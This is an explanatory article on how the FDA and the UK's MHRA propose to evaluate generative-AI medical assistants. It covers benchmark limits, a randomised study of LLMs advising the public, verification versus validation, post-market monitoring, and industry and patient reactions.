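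An automatic grader can agree with doctors 95% of the time and still measure a good device's error rate poorly. Suppose 2% of the assistant's answers are bad, and the grader rejects 5% of the good answers and 80% of the bad ones. Of 1,000 answers, it rejects 49 good ones and 16 bad ones, so the assistant appears to fail 6.5% of the time. If the developers halve the true error rate to 1%, the apparent rate falls only to about 5.8%. They can correct for this if doctors also grade a random sample, but the accuracy of the correction depends on how well they estimate the grader's error rates.

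The FDA accepts that benchmarks may not show how a device will perform in real care. It therefore describes five methods of clinical confirmation: testing on past patients' inputs, silent trials, conversations with trained actors, doctors' judgements of real cases, and a prospective study. Not every device would need a prospective study.

The comparison with doctors has limits. An exam can sample a doctor's knowledge because examiners know from long experience what else people who pass can do. Nobody has that experience with language models, which may pass a hard exam and still make a mistake that no student would. A model may also have memorised the exam paper, which a doctor can't have done. A fault in the assistant also affects more patients than one doctor's bad habit, because it reaches every hospital that uses the assistant.

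### What a benchmark score verifies

If the assistant scores 95% on a benchmark of 1,000 questions and its specification requires 90%, the maker has verified that this version met the requirement on the day of the test, for those questions and that grading method. This is a useful but narrower claim than saying the assistant is 95% accurate in general.

As with large and small lung collapses, each element that matters to safety needs its own target. If the ten elements carry equal weight, a device that scored 99% on nine of them and 59% on recognising emergencies would still average 95%.

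Benchmarks also become less useful over time. Innolitics names three faults in public benchmarks that the FDA is worried about: contamination, saturation and lack of representativeness. Contamination means that test questions were in the model's training data. If 300 of the 1,000 questions had leaked and the model got 99% of those right but 85% of the others, it would score 89%, four points higher than on new questions. The assistant's maker may be unable to check for leaks because it can't see the training data. Saturation means that nearly every model scores near the top, so the benchmark no longer distinguishes good models from better ones.

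A shared exam would let regulators compare scores across applications instead of reading a different test from every maker. But once developers know the exam, they will choose the versions of their products that do best on it, and the questions will gradually become tuning data. The FDA asks whether independent organisations could keep the test questions secret. AdvaMed, an American association of device makers, had already objected to outside testing laboratories in comments on generative AI reported by RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals. It argued that the laboratories could duplicate the FDA's work and might not understand the setting well enough to evaluate a product.

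### Good answers that patients didn't get

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026), a randomised study in *Nature Medicine*, tested whether a model's score on its own predicts how well people do with its help. The 1,298 participants, all in Britain, read medical scenarios from a set of ten, named conditions that might explain the symptoms, and chose what to do, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance. Some used one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), while a control group used whatever source they would normally turn to.

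When given the scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. They did no better than the control group on either measure.

In the conversations, users often left out important details that the models had received when working alone. The models mentioned relevant conditions in many conversations, but mixed them with others, and users didn't always pick out the right ones. Small differences in wording could also change the advice. Two people described similar symptoms of bleeding around the brain, and one was told to seek emergency care while the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

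The researchers also checked whether cheaper tests would have predicted this. Scores on questions in the style of medical licensing exams did not, and neither did conversations in which a second language model played the patient, because the simulated patients did better than the real participants. This is the most direct evidence from 2026 on whether benchmarks predict performance in use, and for members of the public they did not.

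The study used only ten scenarios, and its participants were imagining an illness. Somebody who is actually short of breath may describe it better and care more about the answer. All three models date from 2024, and newer ones are much stronger, so they may ask better questions. But greater medical knowledge alone is unlikely to close the gap, since the tested models already named a relevant condition 95% of the time. The result also doesn't apply to doctors, who know which details to give and which suggestions to ignore.

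If the assistant's specification had required it to name a relevant condition in 90% of written scenarios, that requirement would be partly at fault, because it assumed the assistant would receive a complete description of the illness. A better requirement would set a target for what patients decide after using the assistant, and the maker could test it with volunteers, as Bean and colleagues did. WSGR notes that the FDA is open to measuring the person and the AI together.

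### Verification and validation under new names

Lenz argues that benchmarking and clinical confirmation "essentially describe verification and validation", and wonders whether the new names will help or confuse. Manufacturers will still have to file the results as verification or validation in their quality records. Sorting the methods by the standard definitions shows how far the two pairs of terms match.

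| Method in the FDA's paper | What the result shows | Under the standard definitions |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmarking | Whether answers reach a pass mark fixed in advance | Verification, if the pass mark comes from a written requirement |
| Past inputs from real patients | The same, with more realistic questions | Mostly verification |
| Silent trial | The same, in a working hospital, with nobody acting on the answers | Mostly verification |
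| Conversations with trained actors | How the device copes with a person who talks back | Some of each |
| Doctors' judgement of real cases | Whether experts find the answers acceptable | Validation of the answers, but not of how people use them |
| Prospective study | What users do and what happens to patients | Validation |

Lenz is right that nothing in the list is new and that its two halves roughly match verification and validation. But the FDA separates tests by whether they happen outside the clinic or in clinic-like conditions, while Boehm's questions separate them by whether the evaluator compares the product with a specification or a need. A maker could therefore complete the "clinical" half with past inputs and a silent trial, and never watch a patient use the assistant. None of the first three methods would have revealed the problem that Bean and colleagues found, and trained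 actors might have hidden it as the simulated patients did, by describing their symptoms too well.

She criticizes the FDA more sharply for never discussing how makers should write design inputs, the requirements from which they derive their pass marks. She thinks that discussion should arguably come before any discussion of risk or assessment.

Boehm would have rejected a requirement such as "The assistant shall answer patients' questions safely" as untestable. A maker could instead write that when a patient reports sudden shortness of breath, the next reply must tell them to call an ambulance, and that the 95% lower confidence bound on how often it does so must be at least 0.99. With Wilson's method, the assistant would pass if it did so in 381 out of 381 test conversations. This properly specifies the output, but the inputs are harder to specify. Patients may write that their chest feels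 tight, that they can't manage the stairs or that they are "a bit puffed", and somebody has to decide which of these count as sudden shortness of breath. The X-ray model had the opposite problem, because its maker could describe the inputs but not the rule for reading them.

The FDA's ten elements partly answer the criticism by providing headings under which to write requirements. Some are quite specific, such as how quickly the device reacts as an emergency develops. But they don't include numerical targets or a way to tell when the list of hazards is complete. Lenz's order is also open to question, because a maker needs some idea of the risk before it can choose between 0.90 and 0.99. Her point is stronger for assessment, because an assessor can't decide whether a device passes without a set threshold.

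### Less certainty before release, more monitoring after it

The FDA is also considering whether to accept "greater premarket uncertainty" about a device's benefits and risks if the maker monitors it more closely after it goes on the market. The maker would repeat the benchmarks on a schedule and after changes to the language model, have independent clinicians review samples of real conversations, and look for signs of declining performance. The FDA also asks whether other AI systems could do some of the monitoring, and how to evaluate those systems.

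Innolitics considers this the most important idea in the paper. It argues that a study before release tests one version on one group of patients, and that the company must pay for it before selling anything. Monitoring, in its view, finds failures nobody predicted and lets the company spread the cost. The consultancy has an interest in the outcome, and its author proposed the same trade to an FDA advisory committee in 2024. Its argument about unpredicted failures is still a good one for a device whose users write their own questions.

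Relying on review after release exposes patients to failures before doctors can find them. Suppose the assistant has 10,000 conversations a month and gives dangerous advice in 1 of every 200, so that 50 patients a month receive it. If doctors review 200 conversations chosen at random, they have about a 63% chance of seeing at least one case. Reviewing 200 test conversations before release would give them the same chance of finding the fault without putting patients at risk, provided the test conversations resembled real ones. The argument for review after release is that they may not, because only real patients supply real questions.

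Conversation logs don't record what happens to patients afterward. If an AI assistant wrongly tells someone to rest and their lung collapses that night, a reviewer could notice the bad advice in the log but would need hospital records to learn about the collapse. Monitoring conversations therefore mostly repeats verification on real inputs, and it counts as validation only if the maker also tracks patients' outcomes.

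Lenz doubts that the FDA will make the trade. The agency has said in its guidance on weighing benefits and risks that data collected after release could fill some gaps, but in her experience it has been reluctant to accept this. She adds that some of the monitoring ideas may need new legal powers.

### Reactions to the paper

The docket drew more than 500 comments with varied advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports the two scales but asks for objective criteria and worked examples, because two makers could otherwise place similar devices differently. The Chamber wants requirements to rise gradually with risk, so that companies don't design products around the grid's boundaries. It also opposes treating a device as riskier just because patients use it. A tool that prepares someone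 for their next appointment is less dangerous than one that tells them to change a medicine today.

The Chamber rejects "competency" as a goal because the word implies general, human-like ability. It wants makers to test each task the device is meant to perform, and to report where the device fails and what uncertainty remains. A list of tasks with a target for each is a specification, so on this point the Chamber, a business lobby, is closer to the software-engineering tradition than the regulator is. However, the Chamber's approach doesn't cover the unlisted tasks that patients will ask the assistant to do.

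Vaidya (2026), in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, reports that groups representing doctors and hospitals want device makers to be responsible for safety and performance, arguing that makers are best placed to evaluate their own tools. When a device is built on another company's model, that argument applies better to the company that trained the model than to the device maker.

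People outside the industry told MedTech Dive that they welcomed more monitoring and wanted it to extend further. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, thinks monitoring standards are still too loose and says vendors don't always keep their products working well. She and Generation Patient, a patients' group, worry about general chatbots, which people use for health advice although the FDA doesn't regulate them. The paper covers only medical devices, so products like those Bean and colleagues tested could stay outside the scheme.

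Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that some lawyers question the FDA's authority over devices that can do a doctor's work. In the United States, the states license doctors and the FDA regulates products.

### The British approach

The UK device regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), has not adopted a policy either. It set up an independent commission in September 2025. HTN's *National commission into AI regulation highlights shared accountability, post-market surveillance, innovation* (2026) reports that 73% of the 761 respondents to a call for evidence disagreed that the current rules were sufficient. The commission published its recommendations on 10 September 2026. The agency's chief executive, Lawrence Tallon, welcomed them in MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026), but neither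 the government nor the agency has formally responded yet.

The commission recommends staged authorisation, which it compares to a learner driver's L-plates. A new model would start under close supervision and tight limits, and gain fuller authorisation once it had proved safe and effective in real use. Makers would monitor their devices continuously instead of relying on a single approval. The commission's reason, quoted by HTN, is that identifying and checking changes before release will be increasingly impractical as devices become more adaptive.

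This addresses the main drawback of the FDA's possible trade, since fewer patients would use an untested device and a clinician would be watching. A nurse who read each of the assistant's replies before the patient did could stop the dangerous ones. But the results would then describe how the assistant performs with a nurse checking it. Letting patients read its replies unchecked would be a different use, which the maker would need to validate separately before removing the nurse.
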